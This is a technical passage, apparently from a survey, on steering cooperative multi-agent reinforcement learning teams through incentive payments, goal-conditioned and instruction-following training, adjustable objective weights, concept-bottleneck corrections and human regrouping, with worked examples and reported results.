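The mediator may not know the agents' learning rule. It has a list of candidates that includes the true one, and it can practise on a simulation of each. It then gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them. During that run, it works out which rule they follow from their reactions to earlier bonuses, and maximises the average result over the candidates.

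Huang and colleagues prove that a mediator can bring some common gradient learners arbitrarily close to the best value of $G$, given enough steps, a high enough limit on bonuses, and a nonzero starting probability for every action. In the proof for one such learning rule, the mediator sets bonuses that make each action's advantage proportional to $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy and $\pi_t$ is the current one. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B should choose B 90 per cent of the time but now does so 10 per cent of the time. The logarithm is then 2.2 for B and −2.2 for A. Both values shrink to zero as the agent approaches the target.

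### Steering simulated hunters

The main example is a Stag Hunt, a game in which two agents each choose to hunt or gather. They earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. An agent that hunts alone earns 0, while its partner earns 4. Hunting earns more on average than gathering only if the partner hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so agents that start out cautious usually end up gathering. A bonus of more than 2 for hunting would make it the better choice whatever the partner does.

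Huang and colleagues simulated agents that learned at one of two average speeds, 0.7 or 1.0, with random variation from step to step. The mediator had 500 learning steps. A run counted as a success if the agents' total reward ended within 0.01 of the best possible. The figures are averages over 25 starting policies.

| Steering strategy | Success, slower learners | Cost, slower learners | Success, faster learners | Cost, faster learners |
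|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Estimates the speed during the run | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator usually failed if it assumed that the agents learned quickly when they actually learned slowly. The opposite mistake only wasted money. A mediator that estimated the learning speed avoided most of this waste but failed in 13 per cent of runs with slower learners. An operator who cares much more about success than cost might therefore assume that the agents learn slowly.

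Each figure is the total incentive given over the whole run. Even 10.6 is only slightly more than the two agents earn from one successful hunt. The incentives can be this small because they are needed only until both agents prefer hunting for its own reward.

In a more realistic version, the agents moved around a grid and learned with PPO, using image-processing networks with thousands of parameters. The mediator saw only their recent behaviour, not their policies, and still learned to steer them from hunting hares to hunting the stag. Its position was closer to that of an operator who watches recordings.

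In the largest test, the mediator used bonuses to steer ten agents toward all choosing A. Each agent initially chose A a third of the time. Some might be "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when the bonuses were high, which could earn them more in total. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. All the agents reacted to small bonuses in the same way, so small bonuses couldn't reveal which agents were avaricious. A mediator that chose its early bonuses to expose the differences identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, and then did nearly as well as one that knew the types from the start. With random bonuses, identifying the types took more than 300 steps.

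The ten agents had no rewards of their own, so the mediator didn't have to overcome any existing incentive. In the Stag Hunt tests, the mediator's goal was the agents' own total reward. The method also allows goal functions that conflict with the agents' original rewards, and it doesn't require the final policy to be an equilibrium. But someone still has to write the goal function correctly, and none of these experiments included a person doing so.

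### Payments for agents that may learn in any way

Huang and colleagues assume that each update depends only on the agents' current policies and rewards. In the earlier paper *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), Zhang, Farina and colleagues let agents learn in any way that shrinks their average regret to zero. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned from the best single strategy in hindsight.

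Under this assumption, a mediator with a fixed total budget can fail no matter how long it steers. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents that keep choosing A when the mediator wants B. After an initial period, the agents choose A whenever the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium. To stop A from being an equilibrium, the mediator has to offer a payment that it may then have to make. If the budget is 100 and the game's rewards range from 0 to 1, the agents can choose A in all but 10,200 rounds.

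These agents are unusually hard to steer because they can return to A even after a period at B. The simulated hunters had no incentive to go back once both were hunting, so a small total payment was enough for them. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that a fixed budget will work with every no-regret learner, but such a budget can still work with many ordinary ones.

With a budget that can keep growing, there is a simple payment rule that works for any single-decision game. It builds on earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004). In the game with A and B, the mediator offers each agent 11 for choosing B while its partner chooses A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing for choosing A. An agent's total reward is then:

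| The agent's choice | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 + 11 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

B is now the better choice for each agent, whatever its partner does. The mediator makes the large payment only when the agents disagree, so the payment becomes rare as they settle on B. An unconditional bonus of 11 would also move them to B, but the mediator would keep paying it every round.

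Over a longer run, the mediator can use a smaller payment for agreement, and the average payment per round shrinks towards zero, though progress can be slow. If there are two agents and each one's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the theorem guarantees that after a million rounds the average payment is at most 1.8 per agent and the agents disagree with the target in at most 9 per cent of rounds. Halving both limits takes 16 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, so performance may be better than these limits suggest.

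Tasks with several steps are harder if the mediator sees only what happened. It may need to pay an agent for a choice in a situation that rarely comes up, and rarer situations require larger payments. For any limit on individual payments, some game with enough players needs larger ones. If the mediator can also see what the agents would have done in other situations, one fixed limit works for all games whose rewards run from 0 to 1.

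Payments alone also can't guarantee an equilibrium in which agents have to choose at random. To guarantee one, the mediator must also recommend actions. This limit matters less for a cooperative team, which always has a best joint policy without randomness, but an operator might want random patrols so that an opponent can't predict them.

### What carries over to a cooperative team

In the theory of payments, each agent has its own reward. A cooperative team trains on one shared reward, so it matters where the operator adds the bonus. If the operator adds the bonus of 1 for agent 1's choice of B to the shared reward of independent learners, agent 2 receives the bonus too but can't affect it. Agent 2 therefore still prefers B only when agent 1 chooses B more than half the time.

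For a central learner that compares joint actions, matching on B is worth 11 and matching on A is worth 10, so even a tiny bonus makes B the best choice. The learner still has to discover this, and if A is established and each agent tries B 5 per cent of the time, they try it together only once in 400 steps on average. VDN adds up a separate value for each agent, and with those exploration rates its best fit to the data still favours A for both agents, as it does for independent learners.

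Cost matters much less when the agents are software, since a reward is only a number in the training program. The operator can offer 11 for as long as necessary, and can use penalties as well as bonuses. But large added rewards can distract the agents from the rest of the task. In a task with many steps, a bonus given at every step may also encourage the team to prolong the episode.

The operator of a simulated team has other advantages over the mediator. The operator can copy the team, try a bonus on the copy and start again if the bonus fails. The operator can also check what each agent's policy would do in situations that haven't come up, and can stop training as soon as the team behaves as wanted, whereas a government can't stop companies from learning.

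Some of the assumptions about learning don't carry over easily to cooperative MARL. Huang and colleagues assume that a team's next update doesn't depend on old rewards, but a QMIX team learns from a replay buffer, so its updates depend on both old and current rewards. PPO comes closer to their assumption, although its value estimates also reflect earlier rewards. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues require vanishing regret, which the networks used in cooperative MARL usually don't guarantee, so the theorems don't apply directly. The basic argument for their payment rule is still useful, because an agent that tries B often enough should learn to prefer it if B is better whatever its partner does.

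Temporary payments can correct one kind of misspecified reward. Suppose matching on A earns 10 and matching on B earns 8, but the operator has good reasons to prefer B. B is still an equilibrium, since an agent that switches away from it on its own earns nothing. The operator can pay independent learners to move to B and then stop paying, and they will probably stay. A central learner might later discover that matching on A earns more and switch back.

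If the behaviour the operator wants isn't an equilibrium, the bonus has to stay in place for as long as the team keeps learning. An aircraft guarding a village worth zero points can always raise the team's reward by leaving to put out burning trees. If guarding lowers the team's reward by 40 points per episode, the bonus for guarding has to be more than 40, and if the operator removed it during training, the aircraft would learn to leave the village again.

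## Training a team to accept new goals after deployment

Comments, comparisons and bonuses change a team only while it is learning. An operator who expects to change the goal later can train the policy with the goal as one of its inputs. Cooperative MARL researchers rarely do this because most of their work, as Yuan and colleagues point out, assumes a static setting.

### Making the goal an input

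Besides the agent's history, a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal $g$, which may be a place, an encoded sentence or a set of weights:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,g)$$

Training draws many goals from a range $p(g)$ and rewards the team according to the current one. If $J_g$ is the collective return under goal $g$, training maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[J_g(\pi)\right]$$

After training, the operator changes $g$ and the agents can act differently from the next step, with no update to their networks.

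A team trained on one goal has no input for changing it. The reward defined the goal, and the policy never receives the reward as an input. Adding an input after training doesn't help, because instructions will have no effect if the new connections start at zero and an arbitrary effect if they start at random values. An input that always held the same value during training has the same problem.

Because training maximises the average score, the team can neglect a rare goal. If "guard the village" comes up in 1 per cent of training episodes and the team loses 50 points each time it ignores that goal, ignoring it lowers the average by only half a point. An operator should therefore train the team more often on rare but important goals.

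Some goals are also hard to express. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trains teams to reach a single stated goal instead of using a reward function, but acknowledges that it isn't always clear how to state a task this way. "Reach the village" fits because it describes a situation the aircraft could be in, but "never let the fire near the village" is about the whole episode.

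### One instruction, three robots

ICCO, the system by Yano and colleagues that trains robots on random waypoints, addresses two problems with spoken instructions. An instruction may not fit the task, such as by calling away a robot that is about to stop an invader, and robots may interpret the same instruction differently. Each simulated robot sees only 0.65 metres around itself, about 3 per cent of the field, so if each decides alone whether to obey or chase the invader, all or none of them might chase it.

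After training, an instruction passes through three stages:

1. GPT-4o turns the sentence into waypoints for each robot. Its prompt gives starting positions but leaves out the task.
2. A coordinator combines the waypoints $v$ with the full state $s$ and sends robot $i$ a message $z_i$, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on $s$ and $v$.
3. Each robot takes the action with the highest value $Q_i(h_i,a_i\mid z_i)$, given its own history and its message.

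The robots don't need to communicate with each other, but the coordinator needs a view of the whole field for as long as the team operates.

During training, a robot earns 5 points for picking up a resource, 1 for bringing it home and 4 for hitting an invader, and loses 4 if an invader gets home. It also earns up to 1.3 points per step for moving in the direction of its waypoints. (The printed formula also rewards being far from the nearest waypoint, which is probably a sign error.) Stopping an invader that would otherwise get home is worth 8 points, about as much as following the waypoints perfectly for six steps. The designers fixed the relative sizes of these rewards before training, so an operator can't tell the robots that an order is urgent.

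### Tying behaviour to the message

The robots could still learn to ignore the coordinator's messages. To prevent this, training also maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the messages and what the robots do next. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. A separate network $q$ looks at the robots' next few observations and actions, $\zeta$, and tries to work out which message they received. The bound is

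$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid \zeta,s,v)\right]+H(z\mid s,v)$$

where $H$ measures how varied the messages are. Suppose there are two equally likely messages, so $H=\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the robots ignore them, $q$ can only guess, and the bound is $\ln 0.5+0.69=0$. If their behaviour lets $q$ give the true message a probability of 0.9, the bound rises to $\ln 0.9+0.69\approx 0.59$.

This term makes the robots' behaviour depend on the message, whether or not they follow it correctly. Robots that always went south on the message for north would score just as well. The term also uses the coordinator's message, which may differ from the operator's instruction. Only the obedience reward connects the robots' behaviour to that instruction.

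### What happened when the instruction changed

Yano and colleagues tested their method, ICCO, with instructions that changed during a run. In one test, the robots received waypoints in each quarter of the field in turn, for 145 steps per quarter and 580 steps in total. In another, GPT-4o turned sentences such as "Go Right" or "Spread Out" into waypoints, and the sentence changed every 145 steps. The robots accepted the new instructions without retraining, and ICCO earned more reward than the methods it was compared with in both tests, over 20 trials each.

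The comparison methods included QMIX teams that received the same instructions but had no coordinator. In the first quarter of the field, these teams stayed where they were told but failed to bring resources home or stop invaders, even when every robot could see the full state. ICCO's robots stayed roughly in place and did both jobs. Without the mutual-information term, ICCO also did poorly at the task.

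When told to gather in the centre, which suited the task, ICCO's robots obeyed and performed better than QMIX with the full state. With the other three instructions, they still stopped invaders but collected fewer resources. The study scored each period by reward, so it doesn't show how many steps the robots needed to switch between instructions.

A further test replaced the coordinator with a language model that had received a description of the task and its rewards:

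| Method | Resources picked up | Brought home | Invaders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCO | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 2.9 |
| Language model, robots trained on the task reward | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
| Language model, robots trained without it | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |

If the ranges are standard deviations over the 20 trials, ICCO clearly beat the better language-model team on invaders, but its lead on resources could be due to chance. This difference makes sense because invaders move, and the language model planned from starting positions while the coordinator reacted to the current state.

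Yano and colleagues demonstrated the method on real four-legged robots, using the instruction "Go right". They report that the robots behaved much as they did in simulation, but give no measurements. A motion-capture system tracked every robot, resource and invader, and such tracking would be hard to set up over a forest fire.

### Robots that see different things

The same research group later removed the need for a view of the whole field. In *CoLF* (Despature, Shibata and Matsubara, 2026), two four-legged robots pushed a box to a landmark named in an instruction. Each robot used its own camera and image-recognition model, so they could mistake different objects for the landmark.

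Only one robot, the leader, receives the goal. The follower sees the box, receives the leader's relative position, and learns to predict the leader's next action. Training used MAPPO with exact positions, and the recognition model was added only after training.

In simulation, CoLF got the box within 0.75 metres of the landmark in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 71 per cent for the best MAPPO team, in which both robots were given the goal. With two similar landmarks in view, CoLF succeeded in 79 per cent of trials and the MAPPO team in 29 per cent. Without the prediction training, success fell to 34 per cent, so hiding the goal from the follower wasn't enough on its own. On real robots, CoLF succeeded in 24 of 25 trials across five scenarios and the MAPPO team in 11.

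These results show that the robots agreed on a landmark more often, but agreement doesn't mean they understood the operator. Despature and colleagues assume that the leader identifies the right object but acknowledge that its choice may differ from what the user meant. If the leader is wrong, the follower will help it push the box to the wrong place.

### Orders that interrupt the task

ICCO balances instructions against the task. An operator may instead want the agents to obey at once, even if they do worse at the task. In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction its own reward function, such as a penalty of 50 for using the left cutting board after being told not to. A program issued instructions at random moments, and each new one interrupted whatever the agents were doing.

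Simply rewarding obedience can damage the team's behaviour when there is no instruction. Suppose using the left board earns 100 points normally but only 20 if the ban arrives partway through, and the slower right board earns 90 either way. If the ban arrives a quarter of the time, the left board is worth

$$0.25\times 20+0.75\times 100=80$$

and the team learns to use the right board even when nobody has banned the left one. Something similar happened in the simulated kitchen. The agents avoided banned items at all times and never managed to finish the dishes.

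The paper's method, MAVIC, changes the value estimate at the moment an instruction arrives. It replaces the value of continuing under the new instruction with the value of continuing under the old one. The left board is then worth 100, and the team uses it until the ban takes effect. Like the safely interruptible agents of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the team behaves as if the current situation will last. The drawback is also similar, in that a MAVIC team won't keep an aircraft near the village even if a fire chief often calls for one there.

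In the table, each cell gives the task score without instructions, followed by the share of instructions the team obeyed:

| Training | Cooking | Box pushing | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 152 | 290 | 474 |
| Obedience rewards alone | 4; 93% | 271; 5% | 359; 92% |
| Separate episodes for each instruction | 104; 99% | 268; 6% | 454; 86% |
| MAVIC | 122; 99% | 288; 99% | 439; 93% |

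Box pushing was the hardest case because one instruction sent the robots to small boxes even though the large one was worth 300 points. Only MAVIC teams learned to leave the large box when instructed. In the kitchen, MAVIC scored 20 per cent below a team trained without instructions, although Lin and colleagues write that it eliminates the trade-off between compliance and task performance.

This approach is a better fit than ICCO for an operator who distrusts the task reward, because the reward for an instruction can outweigh the reward for the task. But somebody has to write the instruction's reward before training, and it may be misspecified too. When the instruction ends, the team goes back to the original reward, which still has its faults.

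### Weights the operator can reset

An operator may want a different balance between several aims, which is hard to express as a single order. Multi-objective MARL keeps a separate return $J_k$ for each aim and combines them with weights that the operator chooses:

$$J_{\mathbf w}(\pi)=\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

The policy can take the weights $\mathbf w$ as its goal input, so it becomes $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,\mathbf w)$. *PCHC* (2026) does this for a single humanoid robot by drawing random weights during training and adding them to the robot's observations.

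Suppose two aircraft have to reach a fire behind a bank of smoke, and the team has two joint plans:

| Joint plan | Speed | Safety | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fly straight through | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| One scouts ahead, the other follows | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The better plan changes when weight moves from speed to safety, as with the reckless and careful teams in the goal-shift example. The two plans score the same when safety has a weight of 0.375, so an operator who raised it from 0.2 to 0.35 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the control didn't work.

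Some compromises can't be produced by any choice of weights. Suppose a third plan, flying through slowly, scores 7 for speed and 5 for safety. It is safer than flying straight through and faster than scouting, but whatever the weights, one of those two plans has a higher weighted score. Choosing between those two by coin toss would average 7.5 for speed and 5.5 for safety, better than the slow plan on both counts. But an operator who wants every flight to be reasonably safe might still prefer the slow plan.

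Both aircraft also need the new weights at the same time. If only the second aircraft receives them, it may wait for a scout while the first flies into the smoke.

Agents may coordinate badly even when they all have the same weights. In an example from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two cars meet at a junction without signals. They may crash if both strongly favour speed, or both wait if both strongly favour safety. The paper's method lets each agent choose its own weights, but it trains the agents to choose weights that raise a fixed team reward, so the operator has no weights to reset.

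Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the operator's weights for the team but let each agent learn its own. After each policy update, the software scores new episodes by the team's weights and adjusts each agent's weights in the direction that would have raised that score. One car could then learn to put more weight on yielding while the pair still pursued the balance the operator chose.

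### One adjustable team or many fixed ones

Xia and Herrmann's method trains a new team for each of 21 settings, ranging from all the weight on the task to all the weight on saving energy. The operator would change the balance by loading a different team rather than adjusting a single one.

They compared this with MO-MIX, an earlier method based on QMIX that trains one network with the weights as an input. Each method had 5 million simulation steps in total, so each of the 21 separate teams had only about 238,000. The separate teams still did better in all four tasks. In the task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the separate teams' average weighted score was 40.1, against 36.4 for MO-MIX. Letting agents learn their own weights accounts for little of this difference, since separate teams without that feature scored 39.9.

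The comparison doesn't settle whether one network can handle the whole range. MO-MIX could only stay still or move in one of four directions, while the other teams could also choose how hard to push. Energy use grew with the square of the force, so gentle movements saved a lot of energy, and MO-MIX probably had no way to make them. Each method also had only three training runs, and MO-MIX's scores varied widely between runs in two of the tasks.

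Training a separate team for each setting of the weights becomes impractical as the number of aims grows. Varying the weights in increments of 0.05 gives 21 settings for two aims, 231 for three and 10,626 for five. At 238,000 training steps per team, covering three aims would take 55 million steps. A single network that takes the weights as an input can learn from a sample of settings, but the operator then relies on it to behave sensibly at settings it was not trained on.

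### Goals the training left out

A team can handle new wording better than new goals. MAVIC uses BERT, an existing language model, to encode each instruction, and its agents obeyed three unfamiliar phrasings, such as "the delivery is mine", at least 99 per cent of the time. But when Lin and colleagues entered impossible instructions such as "fly", the agents nearly always chose the same action for all of them. A wildfire team might likewise respond to an unfamiliar order by flying in a way unrelated to it, without signalling a problem. The interface should therefore compare each order with those used in training and prompt the operator to rephrase if none is similar.

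The weights have a similar limit. Changing them can correct the balance between the listed aims, but it can't add a missing aim or fix one that measures the wrong thing. A team trained on speed and safety has no setting for keeping smoke away from the village. If "safety" counts only collisions between aircraft, putting all the weight on it won't protect the village either.

These methods have had little testing in the conditions where an operator would most need them. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) describes language instructions for teams in high-stakes settings as still largely unexplored. In the instruction experiments described here, researchers or programs gave instructions to teams of two or three agents. An operator preparing a larger team could leave some goals out of training, including a few that contradict the task reward, and test the team on them before deployment.

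## Correcting a trained team while it runs

A team trained to take orders can follow only the kinds of orders it practised. If a trained team makes an unforeseen mistake and there is no time to retrain it, the operator can take over the agents' actions, but must keep controlling them until the problem ends. The operator can also correct an agent's estimate of what is happening around it, or change which agents work together, without changing the networks' weights.

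### Estimates a person can overwrite

In a concept bottleneck policy, the layer of human-readable concepts sits between the observations and the action. One concept might be the distance to the nearest fire. If $x_i$ stands for agent $i$'s observations after the first layers have processed them, the agent's action probabilities are

$$\pi_i=g\big(c(x_i),\,r(x_i)\big)$$

where $c$ predicts the concepts, $g$ is the rest of the network and $r$ is an optional side channel for information that has no name. The operator corrects the agent by replacing $c(x_i)$ with other values. The network $g$ stays the same but receives a different input, so the action can change immediately.

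During training, a program supplies the true value of every concept, and the network learns to predict these values while it learns the task.

The tag game in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has two equal teams. Attackers try to reach a goal, and defenders try to tag them first. The attackers followed scripts that sent them up the left side, the right side or in random directions. The defenders trained with MAPPO and predicted five concepts about the attackers: their direction, their distance, whether they were close enough to tag, which one to pursue, and which script they were following. A program acted as the operator, checking every concept at every step and replacing the wrong values.

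In simulation, the bottleneck helped much more than the corrections. With two robots a side, defenders with a bottleneck and no side channel won 83 per cent of games, compared with 19 per cent for defenders with an ordinary network. Corrections raised the win rate only to 84 per cent. It rose more in larger games, from 74 to 80 per cent with three robots a side and from 78 to 86 per cent with five, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

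The researchers then moved the two-a-side team to real wheeled robots without further training. It won 5 of 20 games on its own and 19 of 20 with corrections. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and four of the five concept predictions, all but tagging range, became much less accurate. The typical error in predicting an attacker's direction rose from about 18 degrees to 107, roughly what guessing would give, and the defenders picked the wrong attacker to pursue 92 per cent of the time. The part of the network that chose the actions still worked once it had the right inputs.

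This is the strongest result for editing concepts in a team, but a person might find it hard to repeat. Each defender had 13 concept values, so the program had to monitor 26 at every step, and with five a side it would be 140. The program also calculated the right values from the same observations that the robots received, so a designer who has such a program could leave it running. A person would add more where no program can calculate the right values, for example if a fire chief hears over the radio about a fire that the aircraft can't see.

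Corrections also don't last. In this network, the agent's memory comes before the concept layer, so a corrected value never enters the memory. When the operator stops correcting the value, the agent goes back to its own estimate.

### Why half a correction can be worse than none

The researchers also tried correcting only some of the concepts in the two-a-side game:

| Concepts corrected | Wins in simulation | Wins with real robots |
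|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |
| Tagging range, script and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except the script | 81% | 60% |
| Direction and distance | 78% | 80% |

Three of these partial corrections gave a lower win rate than no correction, two in simulation and one on the real robots. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the real robots, the drop from 25 to 20 per cent is one game in 20.

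It is also odd that the real robots did better with two concepts corrected than with four. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, correcting the range and target without the script made the defenders' predictions of the script worse, perhaps because it changed where they went and what they saw next. Second, the robots collided more often when the program corrected only direction and distance, which made the attackers easier to tag, so some of those wins may have come from collisions.

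More generally, correcting one error can cause trouble if it was cancelling out another. Suppose an aircraft's compass is off by 90 degrees. The aircraft is flying north towards a fire, but its network estimates that it is flying east and that the fire is in the east. It still flies straight to the fire. If the operator corrects only the fire's direction, the aircraft turns left and misses it. Concepts that depend on the same sensor should therefore be corrected together.

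The side channel causes a similar problem. Some of the tag teams had one and predicted only the range, script and target as named concepts, so directions and distances had to pass through the side channel, where nobody could correct them. On the real robots, one such team won 2 of 20 games without corrections and none with them.

Even without a side channel, a concept can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. For example, a network might learn to use whether "in range" is 0.6 or 0.7 as a hint about which way the attacker is facing. Correcting the value to 1 would delete the hint. In image classification, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard model's errors, and attributed this to leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised leakage during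 training, and accuracy then rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to agents, because an agent's mistakes change what it sees next, while an image classifier's answers don't affect which pictures it gets.

### Finding the concepts that matter

An operator with time for only a few corrections needs to know which concepts affect behaviour, which is hard to tell from the concepts' names. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* trained pairs of simulated cooks whose concepts included facts about each other, then overwrote these one at a time with a fixed value. In pairs that had learned to coordinate, the reward dropped only when the edit hid which way the teammate was facing. Pairs trained without that concept relied on whether the teammate was holding soup. Pairs that had learned to work separately did no worse after losing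 all information about the teammate. Two teams with the same list of concepts can therefore react differently to the same correction.

How often an agent uses a concept isn't a reliable guide to how much that concept matters, either. *Prism* (2026) trained a single agent to play Go through a set of learned concepts. Replacing the agent's concept with another changed its move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 tests. *Prism* also tested substituting random moves whenever a particular concept was active. This lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33 per cent of positions, but by 48.2 points for another that was active in only 15.4 per cent.

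The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the designer included. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing concepts for single agents that had trained too briefly to be reliable. After a random subset of concepts was corrected, agents whose concepts were chosen for their effect on decisions earned 87 per cent more reward than the best alternative in a grid world, but only 0.5 per cent more in a boxing game. One version of this selection method could do worse after corrections because it had chosen concepts to suit the predictors' original accuracy.

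A wrong edit to one agent can also harm another. In another game from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, agents pick fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a river. One agent timed its harvesting by watching a second agent clean. When the researchers overwrote the first agent's estimate of the pollution, or of which way the cleaner was facing, it collided with a third agent. The third agent's reward fell too, although nobody had edited its concepts, so an operator watching only that agent would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

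### When the edit can't reach the agents

It also matters where the concepts sit in the system. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put them in the mixing network, which combines the agents' individual values into a team value. Their method, CMQ, has 16 concepts that are meant to represent ways of cooperating. Each one has two learned descriptions (called embeddings), one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and the network blends them according to the probability $\hat p$ that the concept is present:

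$$\hat{\mathbf c}=\hat p\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{+}+(1-\hat p)\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{-}$$

In the paper's example, the network predicts 0.1 for a concept that an expert knows is present, so it blends 10 per cent of the "present" description with 90 per cent of the "absent" one. When the expert replaces 0.1 with 1, the network uses only the "present" description. To prepare the network for such edits, the method randomly replaces some predictions with the true values during training.

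It is unclear where these true values would come from. The training objective contains only the error in the team's estimated value, with no labels for the concepts, so the 16 concepts don't come with names. An expert would have to work out what each one means before deciding that it should be 1.

The larger problem is that agents trained this way don't use the mixing network once they are running. Each agent picks the action its own network scores highest. Suppose an aircraft's network gives flying north a value of 4 and flying south a value of 2, and an edit raises the weight of that aircraft's values in the team total from 1.2 to 3. North's contribution rises from 4.8 to 12 and south's from 2.4 to 6, but the aircraft still flies north. The edit can't redirect an aircraft in flight, though it may help a person understand how the team's value was calculated, and during training it could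 change how credit is divided.

Ge and colleagues tested CMQ's ordinary performance in simulated foraging and StarCraft, with five random seeds, but they report no measurements of what happens after an edit. CMQ did better than the other methods on most maps, and they report an advantage of nearly 20 per cent in average win rate on the hardest ones. So the concepts didn't make the team worse, but these results aren't evidence that a person can correct it.

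Two of the same researchers have since worked on a method that removes this obstacle. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the paired concepts inside each agent's value function, where an edit can change what the agent does. The agents also combine their concepts into a shared summary, which affects how much weight each agent gives its own concepts. They must therefore exchange information while they operate, and an edit to one agent can influence the others.

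People still have to work out what these concepts mean after training. Sun and colleagues did this by measuring which observations each concept helped to reconstruct. In one StarCraft battle, concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy unit. On a complex map, performance fell sharply with only 8 concepts, while 24 worked well. Larger teams may therefore need more concepts, and the operator has to understand each one.

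### Correcting a fact or giving an order

Correcting an agent's false estimate doesn't change its goal, so the agent still does what it learned to do for the original reward. If the wildfire reward gives nothing for protecting the village, correcting "the fire is near the village" from false to true will probably have no effect, because training gave the aircraft no incentive to respond to it.

An operator could enter a false value on purpose. Telling an aircraft that a tree is burning beside the village might bring it there, but it would then drop its water on a healthy tree and fly off for more. In the tag experiments, fixing the value for the attackers' script at "left" made the defenders move left, whatever the attackers were doing. Fixing "in range" at true made the defenders much more likely to try to tag. A false value works only while the behaviour it triggers is what the operator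 wants.

The target concept is different because it represents a choice rather than a fact. During training, it was the nearest attacker and stayed the same until somebody tagged that attacker. An operator who overwrites it is giving an order, not entering false information. The order can still be bad. The team won less often when the researchers made both defenders chase the same attacker.

To let the operator redirect the team, a designer could therefore include choices among the concepts, such as which fire each aircraft takes. This would work much like a goal input, except that each aircraft would choose for itself whenever the operator had no preference. The aircraft would need practice with varied choices, since an aircraft that had always gone to the nearest fire might fly badly when sent to a distant one. Each aircraft would still handle its fire the way the original reward had taught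 it.

### Regrouping the team

HARP, the StarCraft method of Hu and colleagues, lets a person change how the agents divide the work. During training, the software estimates how much each agent contributes to its group. It moves any agent below the group's average into the next group, where it applies the same rule. For example, if three agents contribute 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the third agent moves.

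Once the team is running, the software decides at each step whether to ask for help. It calculates

$$\text{Var}=\alpha\sum_{g}\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{a\in g}\left(Q_g^a-\bar Q_g\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\left(Q_g-\bar Q\right)^2$$

where $Q_g^a$ is the value of agent $a$ in group $g$, $Q_g$ is the value of the group, $G$ is the set of groups, and the bars mark averages. The first part is large when agents in the same group have very different values, and the second when the groups do. The software asks for help when the total is higher than any in a stored history of ten values.

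This rule detects sudden changes rather than poor performance, so a team that is equally confused at every step may never ask. A team that is doing well may ask often, because a total that fluctuated at random, independently from step to step, would be higher than all of the previous ten about one time in eleven.

When the software prompts for input, the person sees the units' relative positions and health on a screen and proposes new groups. A critic then estimates the proposal's value. It represents the team as a network that links each agent to the others in its group, so the order in which the person lists the agents doesn't affect the estimate. If the proposal scores below the current grouping, the person can try another. Hu and colleagues hope that people will learn from this feedback to suggest better groups, but they didn't measure whether anyone did.

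They tested the method in six battles:

| Battle | Wins without a person | Wins with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 8 | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 90.6% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 93.7% | 100% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 93.7% | 100% |

The team asked for help on 2.61 per cent of steps in the easiest battle, around 20 per cent in the two where marines were outnumbered, and less than 25 per cent in all six. At 20 per cent, an operator would get about ten requests in a 50-step battle. That is far less work than controlling every unit throughout, but still a lot of interruptions for one person.

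### What the person contributed

The perfect scores don't show that regrouping works, because in the published procedure the person also supplies actions for the units, which the software carries out. On the two maps with outnumbered marines, the agents had formed a single group with no division of labour. With human help they split up, and healthier units moved forward while weaker ones retreated. Someone who could choose the units' actions might have achieved this without changing the groups. Hu and colleagues didn't test regrouping and action advice separately.

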